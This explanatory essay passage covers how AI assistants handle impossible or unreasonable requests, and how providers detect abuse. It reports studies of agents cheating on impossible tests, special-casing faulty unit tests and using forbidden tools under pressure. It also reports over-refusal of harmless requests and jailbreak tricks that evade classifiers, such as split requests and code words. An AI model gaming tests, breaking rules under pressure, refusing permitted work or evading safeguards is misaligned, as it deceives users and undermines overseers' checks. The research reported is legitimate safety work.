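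On the larger software projects, GPT-5 cheated in 54% of tasks even under strict instructions. The software kept returning failed attempts to the agent and prompting it to continue, although the agent had been instructed to stop. When Zhong and colleagues gave agents a way to end the run and ask for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate dropped to 9%, and o3's dropped from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. An instruction to stop probably works better when the agent has a way to stop, which may also be why the repeated reminders in the record-store task were so harmful.

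Models cheated more often on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent needs to understand a project fairly well before it can find a shortcut. More capable models also tended to cheat more in these tests, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Anthropic runs its own impossible-task tests before it releases a model. *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial online summary, gives figures for Claude Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. "Reward hacking" means satisfying the measure of success without doing the intended work.

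| Test and instructions | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding, no added instruction | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Impossible coding, told not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible computer use, neutral instruction | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Impossible computer use, told not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview cheated less in all four tests, and telling it not to cheat reduced its cheating considerably. The same instruction seems to have made Opus 4.6 cheat slightly more when using a computer, so a warning that works for one model may not work for its predecessor. These cheating rates are not comparable with those from ImpossibleBench, which used different tasks. They also predate Anthropic's latest models, but they show that impossible tasks were still leading models to break rules in 2026.

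### When the safe method keeps failing

A user can also make an ordinary task impossible by refusing to accept that it has failed. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) reproduced this situation in 979 workplace scenarios. Each agent had a safe tool and a harmful one, both simulated. The researchers told the agent that either would complete the task, but warned it not to use the harmful one and described the damage that tool would do. The safe tool then failed every time, with an error message stating that the agent was not at fault.

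After up to 12 turns, or sooner if it gave up, the agent received the next, more insistent message. There were 12 of these messages, with rising stakes such as tighter deadlines or greater losses, and the later ones came from more senior people.

Sehwag and colleagues measured how often agents used the harmful tool at least once in a scenario. Without pressure, OpenAI's o3 did so in about 2% of scenarios, and the small open-weights model Qwen3 8B did so in about 58%. Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 79.0%. When the researchers asked, the models identified the harmful tool as unsafe more than 99% of the time on average.

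OpenAI's o4-mini was also more likely to use a harmful tool when its name sounded harmless. It did so in 59.3% of scenarios, compared with 15.8% when the name sounded harmful, although the tool's description and warning were the same. This resembles what Wu and colleagues found with alarming and mild wording, except that here the model was choosing an action instead of answering a question.

The extra turns given to agents under pressure probably also contributed to their higher failure rates. These agents could take up to 156 turns, compared with 12 without pressure, and any use of the harmful tool counted as a failure. They therefore had more chances to use it and saw the safe tool fail more often. A control with the same number of turns and only neutral reminders would show how much the deadlines and threats added. The distinction may matter little in practice, since a user who keeps pressing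 provides both the pressure and the extra turns.

### Is the agent desperate?

An agent that deletes protected records after six reminders to finish its task can look desperate. Some agents in PropensityBench cited the pressure when justifying their use of the harmful tool. Such statements are weak evidence of what happens inside a model, because it has learned from human writing how people under pressure explain themselves.

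Researchers can look for better evidence in a model's activations. In 2026, Anthropic researchers reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an activation pattern associated with the concept of desperation. They changed the strength of this pattern directly, much as Arditi and colleagues did with the refusal direction. Strengthening it made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks that it couldn't solve properly, while strengthening a pattern associated with calm made cheating less likely.

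The pattern therefore influences behaviour, but that doesn't show that the model feels desperate. A model needs some internal representation of desperation to predict how a desperate character in a novel will behave. The same representation could affect the model's own choices without the model experiencing anything. The Anthropic researchers drew no conclusion about whether the model has feelings. Answering the question of model welfare, whether a model has interests that matter morally, would require other evidence.

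Luo and colleagues also state that current agents do not experience emotion or injustice, but their experiment doesn't establish this because it measured only what agents did. Although some of the agents' responses resembled those of badly treated employees, resentment doesn't easily explain why violations increased after protective colleagues and a supportive supervisor arrived.

Nobody has reported measuring the desperation pattern in the record-store task, so its role there is unknown. A simpler explanation for the violations is that each reminder to finish gives the user's goal more weight against a rule the agent has read only in a manual. Measuring the pattern before and after each reminder would help test this explanation, especially if researchers also weakened the pattern and recounted the violations.

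### Would a dishonest user get the same result?

None of these studies tested a user who deliberately set an impossible task to get the model to break a rule. In the clearest results, the users are not malicious. The user with the overfull record store just wants more space, and a wrong unit test is usually a programmer's mistake. Sehwag and colleagues treat the agent, not the user, as the possible source of harm. Workerville includes outsiders who ask for protected material, and one who falsely claims authority, but it was not designed to test whether a user could benefit from setting an impossible task.

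Still, it is reasonable to infer that users could exploit an agent this way deliberately. An employee who wanted the protected records gone could give the agent the same instruction as an honest colleague, and also say that he trusted it. If the agent received identical input from both employees, his motive could not affect its behaviour.

We can't tell from this inference how often such an attempt would succeed. The researchers chose tasks in which a rule blocked the goal, whereas a dishonest user would first have to find such a task and an agent with permission to do the damage. But he could adapt his replies, which the scripted users could not, so the measured rates might be too low for him.

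## How should an assistant answer an unreasonable request?

An assistant can answer an unreasonable request in several ways, and refusing is often not the best one. The mildest is to do what the user asks, which suits most tedious requests that fit into a reply. If only part of the task is possible or acceptable, the assistant can do that part and tell the user what it left out. It can also ask what the user needs the result for, suggest another way to get it, or decline. In some products it can end the conversation, which stops the user from sending more messages in that chat.

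Responses further along this range usually burden honest users more. A question takes a few seconds to answer, while a refusal may leave someone without help. But a question is useful only if honest and dishonest users would answer it differently, or if the answer might change the task. For example, someone who asks for ten thousand lines about the sea may only need filler text to test a spreadsheet, in which case fifty lines copied many times would do. Asking the balloonist whether he is really in a balloon is useless, because anyone who tells that story will say yes, whether or not it is true.

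An assistant that does only part of a task has to say so, but disclosure doesn't make every response acceptable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a programming task in which one unit test expected a wrong value. Opus 4 wrote a correct solution, then added a special case to pass the faulty test and mentioned this in a closing note. The note was honest, but the user still received code built to give a wrong answer. When the researchers asked it to report faulty tests, Opus 4 left the code correct and explained the test's error. Across similar impossible tasks, this instruction cut cheating from 51% to 19% in Opus 4 and from 51% to 7% in Sonnet 4. It made almost no difference to the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, which cheated about 80% of the time with or without it.

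### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) ranks instructions by their source. Its root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them. They are followed by OpenAI's system-level instructions, developers' instructions, users' instructions, and finally guidelines that context is enough to override. OpenAI has since revised the document, so the current wording may differ. Anthropic also sets a few absolute prohibitions in Claude's constitution, but it mostly gives Claude reasons and asks it to weigh them.

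OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to do tedious work. OpenAI tells the assistant to follow every applicable instruction unless it is beyond the assistant's capabilities, which leaves no exception for dull or pointless work. If the assistant can't follow an instruction, it should say so and carry out the rest, and refuse only if it has no way to proceed. Anthropic does not regard an unhelpful answer as automatically safe. Its constitution allows Claude to decline part of a task, with or without giving reasons, but treats it as dishonest to hand over a deliberately weaker result while pretending otherwise.

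Hypothetical framing can change what is appropriate. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing, but no story can lift a root rule. Anthropic considers it overcautious to refuse to engage with fiction and thought experiments, though it also wants Claude to resist role-play and hypotheticals used to undermine Claude's values. Under both companies' documents, an assistant playing a pirate may therefore swear but may not explain how to make a nerve agent.

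An assistant should, up to a point, give users the benefit of the doubt about claims it can't check. In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* listed assuming the best intentions and asking clarifying questions among its default behaviours. That first draft discussed a user who falsely claims to own a shop to learn how shoplifters work. OpenAI blamed the user, rather than the assistant, for such misuse. Anthropic similarly holds that someone who gives false context is partly responsible for the resulting harm.

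Anthropic also asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the answer that works best for all of them. This resembles the earlier calculation about people locked out of their homes, but it also considers how severe the harm could be. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million is dangerous, and grant others even if most senders have bad intentions, because the answer could do little damage.

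Repeating a request should not, by itself, change the answer. OpenAI gives the assistant's earlier messages no authority, so conceding once is no reason to concede again. A user's commands or moral appeals also should not affect how the assistant interprets higher-priority instructions. Anthropic likewise wants Claude to withstand persistent pressure. Salmani and Lewis's tests of long conversations show that models can fall far short of this aim. The assistant should reconsider, however, if the user provides relevant new information.

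### The ten thousand lines and the balloonist

For the list about the sea, the two documents lead to the same answer. No rule forbids the request, so the assistant should start writing. If the list won't fit into one reply, the assistant should say so at the start, write as many lines as it can and offer to continue. It may suggest a script, which would be quicker, but it shouldn't secretly use one after the user has asked it not to. It doesn't need to ask the user to justify the request.

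The balloonist who asks the airline's assistant for a forecast is a harder case. OpenAI ranks developer instructions above user requests, so the airline's ban on discussing the weather takes precedence, and his appeal to the assistant's conscience can't change what the ban means. OpenAI promises people easy access to safety-critical information in ChatGPT, but only encourages other companies to offer the same in products built on its models. The assistant should therefore withhold the forecast unless one of OpenAI's own rules about danger to life applies.

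Anthropic would want Claude to follow the ban too, because the airline has a plausible reason for it. Customers might take a remark about the weather as a prediction of delays. But Anthropic doesn't let any operator stop Claude from telling a user that it can't help with something, or from giving emergency contacts or basic safety information when a life is at risk. Tomorrow's forecast is arguably basic safety information for a man in a balloon.

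The assistant doesn't have to decide whether the balloonist is lying. His request creates a dilemma by leaving out other sources of help. The assistant can say that it can't discuss the weather here and tell him to contact the emergency services or air traffic control at once. They can help a real balloonist more than an airline's chatbot could, and someone who made up the story gets nothing that the airline wanted withheld.

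### Safe completions

Providers used to train models mainly to choose between complying in full and refusing. This works poorly when the same information serves both honest and dishonest people. The model may give dangerous detail when a request looks innocent, and it gives honest users nothing when their request looks suspicious. Anthropic noticed the problem with innocent-looking requests in Opus 4. The model gave harmless replies to more than 98% of clearly forbidden requests, and most of its failures came from missing a subtle harmful intention.

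In 2025, OpenAI researchers described an alternative in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. Their training judges the answer instead of sorting the request into acceptable and unacceptable. One score, from 0 to 1, measures how safe the reply is, and another measures how helpful it is. The reward is their product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

A reply can score well on helpfulness without doing exactly what the user asked, for example by explaining the problem and offering a safe alternative. With invented scores, three replies to a question about opening a lock without a key might compare like this:

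| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| How such locks work in general, and how to find a locksmith | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |

Because the method multiplies the helpfulness and safety scores, a perfectly helpful but completely unsafe reply earns nothing. Adding the scores would give that reply half of the maximum. For the list about the sea, any honest reply is safe, so the reward depends on helpfulness alone and the method gives the model no reason to refuse.

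OpenAI's researchers reported that safe-completion training made models safer than refusal training did, especially on requests with both good and bad uses. They also reported that the remaining failures were less severe and the models were more helpful. The researchers compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many other ways, but they also ran controlled experiments on the safety training itself, which are better evidence. These are all OpenAI's own evaluations. OpenAI adopted safe completion as the refusal style in its Model Spec in September 2025.

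The method has a weak point if each reply is scored separately, because a patient user might collect several safe partial answers and combine them into something unsafe.

### The cost of refusing too much

Strict models turn away people with good reasons to ask. Anthropic's tests for over-refusal include a question about how to recognise that someone may be in forced labour. A model that refused because of the subject would fail the people its caution should protect.

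Röttger and colleagues made the problem measurable in 2023 with XSTest, which contains 250 safe requests, many containing alarming words, and 200 unsafe ones for comparison. A later benchmark, OR-Bench, collects harder examples of harmless requests that seem toxic. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) ran both benchmarks on four models from 2024 and 2025.

On XSTest, GPT-4.1 refused 41% of requests, DeepSeek-V3.1 38%, Llama 3.3 70B 36% and o4-mini 76%. These rates include refusals of unsafe requests, so they don't measure over-refusal. A perfect model would refuse only the 200 unsafe requests out of 450, or about 44%, so the first three models look reasonable. But o4-mini over-refused, because even if it refused all 200 unsafe requests, it must also have refused about 142 of the 250 safe ones, or 57%.

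Refusal rates on OR-Bench were more extreme, at 48% for GPT-4.1, 87% for DeepSeek, 30% for Llama and 100% for o4-mini. Mittal describes all 1,974 of these requests as benign, but elsewhere gives the size of the benign set as 1,319. OR-Bench also has a set of about 600 toxic requests, which may account for the difference. If the other 655 requests were toxic and DeepSeek refused them all, it would still have refused about 81% of the benign ones. Mittal also counted requests blocked by Microsoft's Azure content filter as refusals, so some of the refusals may not have come from the models.

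This strictness did little to make DeepSeek safer, since it refused only 14% of harmful requests when Mittal used reworded versions of them. A model can evidently refuse most harmless requests on one test and still answer most harmful ones on another, which fits Wu and colleagues' finding that wording influences refusals too much.

The problem persists in newer models, and safety training can make it worse, as it did in the small model that Fu and colleagues studied. OpenAI was still working on it in March 2026, when it updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats.

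### Do models follow the rules they state?

A provider's document describes the behaviour the provider wants, and OpenAI concedes that its released models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented tests of how well the models follow it. Mittal's audit instead compared models' behaviour with their own descriptions of what they refuse.

Mittal asked the four models what they did by default for each of 45 categories of harm, when they refused, when they complied and whether framing made a difference. A judge model then classified each stated rule as absolute (no exceptions), conditional (the model will help in specified circumstances) or adaptive (the response also depends on how the user frames the request). The models then received 450 harmful requests and 9,000 reworded versions, including translations, slang and misspellings,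 in new conversations that did not mention these rules.

The consistency score in the table is the average share of replies that matched the stated rule, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Categories with an absolute rule | Consistency | Refused, original wording | Refused, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 0.55 | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76% | 0.29 | 66% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | 0.25 | 56% | 19% |
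| o4-mini | 44% | 0.80 | 94% | 75% |

The two models that most often claimed to refuse without exception were the least consistent. All four models gave the same type of rule in only five of the 45 categories. In 13 categories, o4-mini stated no usable rule, sometimes because it refused to describe one. Mittal left these categories out of o4-mini's score. Counting them as zero lowers the score to 0.57, barely above GPT-4.1's.

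Low consistency doesn't always mean unsafe behaviour. DeepSeek stated that it refused all religious proselytising, then wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism when asked. The post was harmless, so the mistake was in the rule it had stated. Mittal acknowledges that pressing the models for precise criteria may have led them to make firmer commitments than they otherwise would. The scores also depend mostly on reworded requests, which outnumbered the originals 20 to 1.

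The paper calls the judge external, but it was DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the four models under test. Classifications by a second judge, GPT-4o, matched in 156 of 180 cases, and 18 of the 24 disagreements concerned o4-mini, so favouritism is an unlikely explanation for the large gaps. The drop in refusals after rewording doesn't depend on how the rules were classified. Users can't rely on an assistant's account of its own limits to predict what it will do, so testers have to send the requests to find out.

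### Ending the conversation

In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end a conversation. It told the models to do so only when the user asked or as a last resort after attempts to redirect the user had failed, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic bans sustained abuse of Claude AI models*. Anthropic also told Claude not to end a conversation when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. People in crisis can be hostile or repetitive, and ending the chat could cut them off from the only place where they were talking about it.

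Ending a conversation restricts the user very little. According to BrainAI Pro's *Anthropic's Claude can now end 'persistently harmful or abusive' conversations* (2025), he can start a new one immediately, or edit an earlier message and try again from there. A determined user loses a few seconds and whatever pressure had built up in the old thread. Losing that thread may matter more than it seems, because earlier concessions can weaken later refusals.

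Anthropic tested Opus 4's ability to end conversations before releasing the model. An auditing model, also based on Claude, played 850 users in 18 categories, and Opus 4 could leave at any time. The researchers counted the conversations that Opus 4 ended before the seventh turn, because Claude ended conversations with itself at that point on average. Opus 4 left most often when users wanted harmful content, violations of privacy or sexual content, and least often when they wanted help with code, legal advice or an explanation of a concept. In a published example, it offered help after each of two insulting messages and then left, much sooner than the released feature is supposed to act.

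Anthropic took the pattern as further evidence that Claude may have genuine preferences, but warned readers to interpret its welfare findings with extreme caution. That caution is justified because safety training teaches Claude to avoid the same subjects, and could produce the pattern even if Claude has no preferences that matter morally.

Other models leave too, but how often depends on how researchers offer the exit. In *The LLM Has Left the Chat* (2025), Ensign, Sleight and Fish had models continue real conversations, which they could leave by using a tool, writing a phrase, or answering a direct question about whether they wanted to go. The models left in 0.28% to 32% of cases. After correcting for two sources of overestimation, the researchers put the real rate between 0.06% and 7%. Jailbreaks made models refuse less but leave more. An exit might therefore stop some requests that get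 past a model's refusals, but the rate of leaving varies too much to make it a reliable safeguard.

### The rule against cruelty

After introducing this feature, Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it would ban "sustained and needless" cruelty to its models, effective 12 November. The ban is intended for extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose", according to the announcement quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?*. It exempts common forms of frustration and pushback, dark creative themes, and model testing and research.

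A user may therefore swear at Claude over a wrong answer or write a torture scene with it without breaking this rule. The exemption for research is narrower, because a separate clause still bans unauthorised jailbreaking. The exemptions come from the announcement, and the only limit in the clause itself is the phrase "sustained and needless". Anthropic placed the clause in a list with harassment, the promotion of suicide and non-consensual intimate images.

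Anthropic did not immediately respond when a reporter asked what counts as abusive or cruel, according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*. Anthropic enforces the rule mainly by letting Claude end the conversation, which Claude can now do in both the Claude.ai app and Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Anthropic can also suspend an account under its general policy.

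The rule followed a public controversy that Anthropic's announcement did not mention. Researchers had reported a "pain axis" in language models, and someone used the finding to build an "AI torture chamber" that made models produce desperate pleas, according to Engadget's *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior' toward its AI models* (2026). These pleas, like the statements of agents under pressure, are poor evidence of what a model experiences.

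### Is the rule for Claude or for people?

Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026) reported that when Anthropic introduced Claude's ability to leave, the company described itself as "highly uncertain" about Claude's moral status but said it was looking for ways to reduce the risk, with little downside, in case the model's welfare matters. Anthropic's argument holds without proof that Claude suffers, as long as the chance isn't negligible and the precaution has few drawbacks. According to Nautilus, few scientists believe that current chatbots can feel pain, though many won't rule it out.

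Another argument is that cruelty to chatbots may harm the people who are cruel. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Nautilus that abusing chatbots would be "brutalizing for our minds", an idea with roots in Kant. Cameron Berg, the lead researcher on the pain study, called it a bad social habit whether or not the systems experience anything. The argument doesn't require Claude to be conscious, but it does depend on cruelty spreading from chatbots to people, which is an empirical question. Some scientists think people abuse chatbots because they seem a safe outlet. If the anger stayed there, the argument would be much weaker.

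Berg's study also suggests a practical reason for restraint. The preprint reported that models could be driven to harm users, for instance by deleting their photos, to escape a simulated state of pain. If so, abusing a model could be dangerous even if the model isn't conscious. But the researchers induced that state deliberately, so the experiment doesn't establish that insults in an ordinary chat would have the same effect.

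Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, disagrees that such precautions have little downside. In an essay published the month before Anthropic announced the rule, he argued that the company was in effect training Claude to believe that it may be conscious and may deserve rights, and that controlling a highly capable system with that belief "may well be impossible". He was criticising Anthropic's general approach, including the constitution, and his company competes with Anthropic, but he could still be right about the risk.

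Seth shares some of this concern, though he thinks people should not abuse chatbots. He and other experts told Nautilus that the rule could end up in training data and lead Claude to act as though it had moral standing, and so to resist human oversight. But abusive conversations can also become training data, and Adnan Masood, an AI architect at the technology company UST, hopes the rule will keep models from learning that hostility is normal. Researchers could test both predictions by training otherwise identical models with and without each kind of text, then measuring how often they resist correction.

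The journalist Kat Tenbarge objected to the priorities she saw in the rule, telling her readers that technology companies would moderate violence against AI before violence against women and minorities. Anthropic's policy bans harassment and non-consensual sexual images in the same list as cruelty to models, so her criticism applies better to what companies enforce than to what Anthropic has written. Hindustan Times suggested that companies might use claims of consciousness to escape liability for what their products do, but the rule doesn't change who is liable.

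The disagreement with Suleyman is mostly about what Anthropic teaches Claude. Anthropic could set a rule about users' conduct without teaching Claude anything about consciousness, just as a café can ask a customer to leave for screaming at the ticket machine without taking a position on whether the machine is conscious. Anthropic instead chose to justify letting Claude end conversations by citing Claude's possible welfare, and Suleyman thinks that justification is dangerous.

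### Could a tedious request break the rule?

Tedium alone is almost certainly not grounds for ending a conversation. A demand for ten thousand lines about the sea may be sustained and needless, but the behaviour must also be abusive or cruel, and asking a program to do dull work is neither in the ordinary sense of the words. Anthropic's testing also doesn't suggest that Opus 4 ended conversations because they were pointless. The tests with simulated users included a category for nonsensical interactions, but Anthropic doesn't name it among those the model ended most often.

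If a user sent endless tedious requests to torment the model, the objection would be to his aim, since the tedium would only be his method. The rule as announced does not apply to a user who sends the same requests to fill a spreadsheet, because he has a discernible purpose.

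## How do providers detect and restrict abusive users?

Ending one conversation does little to stop a user who can open another right away. Providers also run separate programs that screen what users and models write, and they act against whole accounts. *Building safeguards for Claude* describes Anthropic's layers of safeguards, which include writing policies, influencing training, enforcing rules in real time and looking for new kinds of misuse. A classifier may block a request or a reply within moments. Other programs can search a whole conversation, or everything an account has sent, for patterns that no single message reveals. Staff may then investigate, and the provider can warn the user, slow their requests or close their account.

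The assistant's own refusals are the first safeguard, and they sometimes fail. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 on harmful requests without these outside checks and judged 97.98% of the replies harmless when developers' software called the model directly, and 99.17% with Claude.ai's standing instructions added. In a few longer conversations about influence operations, the model correctly refused, then gave in to social pressure or claims of authority, often calling its earlier caution excessive. Flattering the assistant doesn't necessarily affect a separate classifier, although other tricks might.

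### Screening requests and replies

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the best-documented screen, which Anthropic's researchers developed. They wrote rules about which content to allow, used a language model to generate examples of allowed and forbidden content, and trained one classifier to judge users' inputs and another to judge the model's outputs. For example, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons. The system mainly guards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it wouldn't block the balloonist's request for a forecast.

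According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. In a public contest, testers found one universal jailbreak, a strategy that works on most forbidden questions in a subject.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that judging inputs and outputs separately was a weakness. Some attackers split a harmful request into pieces that looked harmless. Others had the model answer in code words, so that a reply about dangerous chemicals seemed to be about food flavourings. The researchers therefore built an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the request while the model is still writing. It was harder to fool but cost 50% more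 to run.

The researchers reduced the computation needed by checking traffic in two stages. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, which scores the model's activations much like the projection onto the refusal direction, but with weights learned from examples. The probe adds almost no computation because the model already computes its activations. For one open model, the researchers estimated that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The system uses a running average of the scores so that one odd word doesn't trigger an alarm. If the average is high, a larger classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

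| System | Computing cost, first version = 100 | Serious weaknesses per 100,000 test attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computing cost is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the final rate is based on only one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. At the rate of the system in the row above, testers would have expected about 1.7 weaknesses and would have found one or none nearly half the time by chance. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Experts outside the contest did find some for the version with two classifiers, using considerable effort and automated tools.

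Anthropic emphasises that refusals fell from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for comparison, it refused only 0.073% of live traffic, so the new architecture explains little of the drop.

OpenAI also screens in stages. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about processor design, describes how small, fast classifiers select what OpenAI's slower "Safety Reasoner" assesses. The reasoner sometimes runs in the background so that users don't have to wait. A background check may finish too late to stop the reply, but it can still lead to action against an account.

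### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate screen produces mostly false alarms when abuse is rare. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 conversations is abusive, and that a screen catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. Out of a million conversations, 100 are abusive and the screen catches 95 of them. It also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 innocent ones. The share of alarms that are right is

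95 ÷ (95 + 5,000) ≈ 1.9%.

A provider that banned a user after every alarm would ban about 53 innocent users for each abusive one. Catching all 100 abusive conversations would raise the share of banned users who are abusive to only 2.0%. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would raise it to 16%.

A second screen can help because it examines only the 5,095 flagged conversations. If it confirms 90% of the abusive ones and 2% of the innocent ones, about 86 true alarms and 100 false ones remain, so 46% of the remaining alarms are correct. However, the two screens together miss 14 or 15 abusive conversations, while the first alone misses five.

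This calculation assumes that innocent conversations flagged by the first screen are no more likely than others to be flagged by the second. In practice, many of the 5,000 innocent conversations probably do look suspicious, perhaps because a toxicologist or a crime writer wrote them. If the second screen wrongly confirms 20% of them, 1,000 false alarms remain and only about 8% of alarms are correct. A second screen is therefore more useful when it relies on different evidence. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than two separate classifiers did, which helps explain why combining them worked well.

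Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, ran two detectors on 777,453 English conversations from 2023, mostly from a website where people compare chatbots. One searched for phrases such as insults and commands to ignore earlier instructions. The other, OpenAI's moderation classifier, looked for toxic content. A language model then judged samples of the flagged messages.

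The moderation classifier flagged 16,484 messages for harassment or hate. Judging by the samples, about 13% of these were hostility aimed at the assistant, compared with 35% of the 3,240 that the phrase detector also flagged. Requiring both detectors to flag a message would make the flags much more reliable but discard about half of the genuine cases that the moderation classifier found.

Burdensome and contrived requests are especially hard for content filters to detect. Zeng and colleagues found that demanding language and jailbreak commands often contain nothing toxic, which makes them "invisible to a content classifier". When their phrase detector flagged demanding language, it was right only 16.5% of the time, partly because it also flagged harmless instructions to answer yes or no. For jailbreak commands, it was right 82.4% of the time. These figures come from people testing chatbots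 in 2023, and abuse may be rarer among ordinary users.

A low false-alarm rate can still affect many people. If a screen wrongly blocks 0.05% of requests, someone who sends 1,000 has about a 39% chance of at least one wrong block, assuming the blocks are independent. In practice, wrong blocks probably fall more heavily on some users than others. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did, so a chemist might be blocked repeatedly while most people never are. This is a good reason for Anthropic not to treat a block as proof of a violation.

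### Guard models and written policies

Operators can add ready-made guard models, which label text as safe or unsafe. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 of them against over 1,000 rules extracted from more than 150 real policy documents in areas such as finance, law and social media. Loosely restricted language models wrote examples that broke each rule, and a model then turned these into acceptable examples on the same topics, so a guard that reacts only to the topic will do badly.

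The table gives the share of violations that five of the guards caught in four areas.

| Guard model | Finance | Law | Writing code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 86.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% | 90.0% |
| WildGuard (AllenAI) | 77.1% | 63.8% | 50.3% | 86.2% |
| LLM Guard, using GPT-4o | 75.6% | 55.7% | 33.1% | 90.2% |
| LlamaGuard 4 (Meta) | 60.6% | 65.8% | 29.0% | 75.9% |
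| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 1.8% |

Microsoft's filter screens for broad categories such as hate and violence, which may explain why it missed financial misconduct. But it also caught only 11% to 13% of violations on social media. Kang and colleagues found that guards tended to miss violations more often than they flagged acceptable text, and that attackers could weaken all of them by adding misleading material to a request.

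Good scores on such a test can overstate how well a guard would perform on live traffic. If half of the test examples broke a rule, the IBM guard's finance scores imply that about 95% of its alarms were right and that it flagged about 4% of the examples that broke no rule. With the same error rates, if only 1 in 10,000 live conversations were abusive, about 0.2% of its alarms would be right.

### When the purpose appears only over many turns

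A classifier that reads one message at a time can't detect abuse that is visible only across several messages. For example, a man might ask an assistant when a certain gym closes, which nearby streets are poorly lit, and how to tell whether a parked car has a camera. Each question has ordinary uses, but they look threatening if he mentioned ten messages earlier that his former girlfriend trains there and has blocked his number. The same problem arises when someone builds up a contrived scenario gradually or collects a forbidden answer in small pieces.

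Zeng and colleagues found that jailbreak commands were concentrated in users' first messages, while insults and threats built up as conversations went on. Many of the commands were copies: the 6,403 matches included only 2,199 different texts. Screening first messages should therefore catch many copied jailbreaks, but it can't catch a plan that the user reveals slowly.

Flagging a conversation whenever any one message looks bad doesn't solve the problem, because false alarms accumulate. If each message has an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, an innocent conversation with 40 user messages has about an 18% chance of triggering at least one. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) compared this method with reading the whole conversation at once, using 2,400 conversations, about half of them attacks. ShieldGemma, a guard model from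 Google, missed 77.5% of attacks when it judged messages separately and 83.5% when it read the whole conversation. But judging messages separately also raised its false-alarm rate from 10.0% to 19.6%.

Neither method worked well there, and reading more text does not guarantee better judgement. Long stretches of harmless text can also hide the unsafe part from a classifier, as Chen and colleagues found in LongGuard. A system trained on whole conversations may do better. The one described in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) first turns each message into a compact numerical summary, then compares the summaries and looks back at the details where necessary.

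Researchers at the security company Zscaler tested their detector on 14,038 conversations. It had an F1 score of 0.94, where 1 means catching every attack with no false alarms. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 0.87 and raised twice as many false alarms. Independent tests would be useful, given the researchers' affiliation.

The compact summaries also reduce computation. If a conversation has 40 messages of 500 tokens each, reading every message once means processing 20,000 tokens, while rereading the whole conversation after each new message means processing 410,000. Providers can avoid most of this repetition by saving intermediate results, but then they have to store some information about the conversation.

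Providers may need to keep a record of a user's inputs to detect such requests in time. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026), a study of hateful picture stories made from harmless-looking images, recommends that providers store the inputs in sequence and judge what they mean together before generating each new image. The study's monitor caught most of the hateful stories with very few false alarms. A user who spreads the story over several conversations or accounts could still avoid a monitor that covers only one conversation.

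### Requests whose harm is their cost

Some requests do harm only by using up computing power. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, includes "unbounded consumption" in its 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models. The category covers excessive use that slows a service, makes it unavailable or runs up the operator's bill. Such a request can be short and polite, because a single sentence may call for a very long answer or a lot of hidden reasoning.

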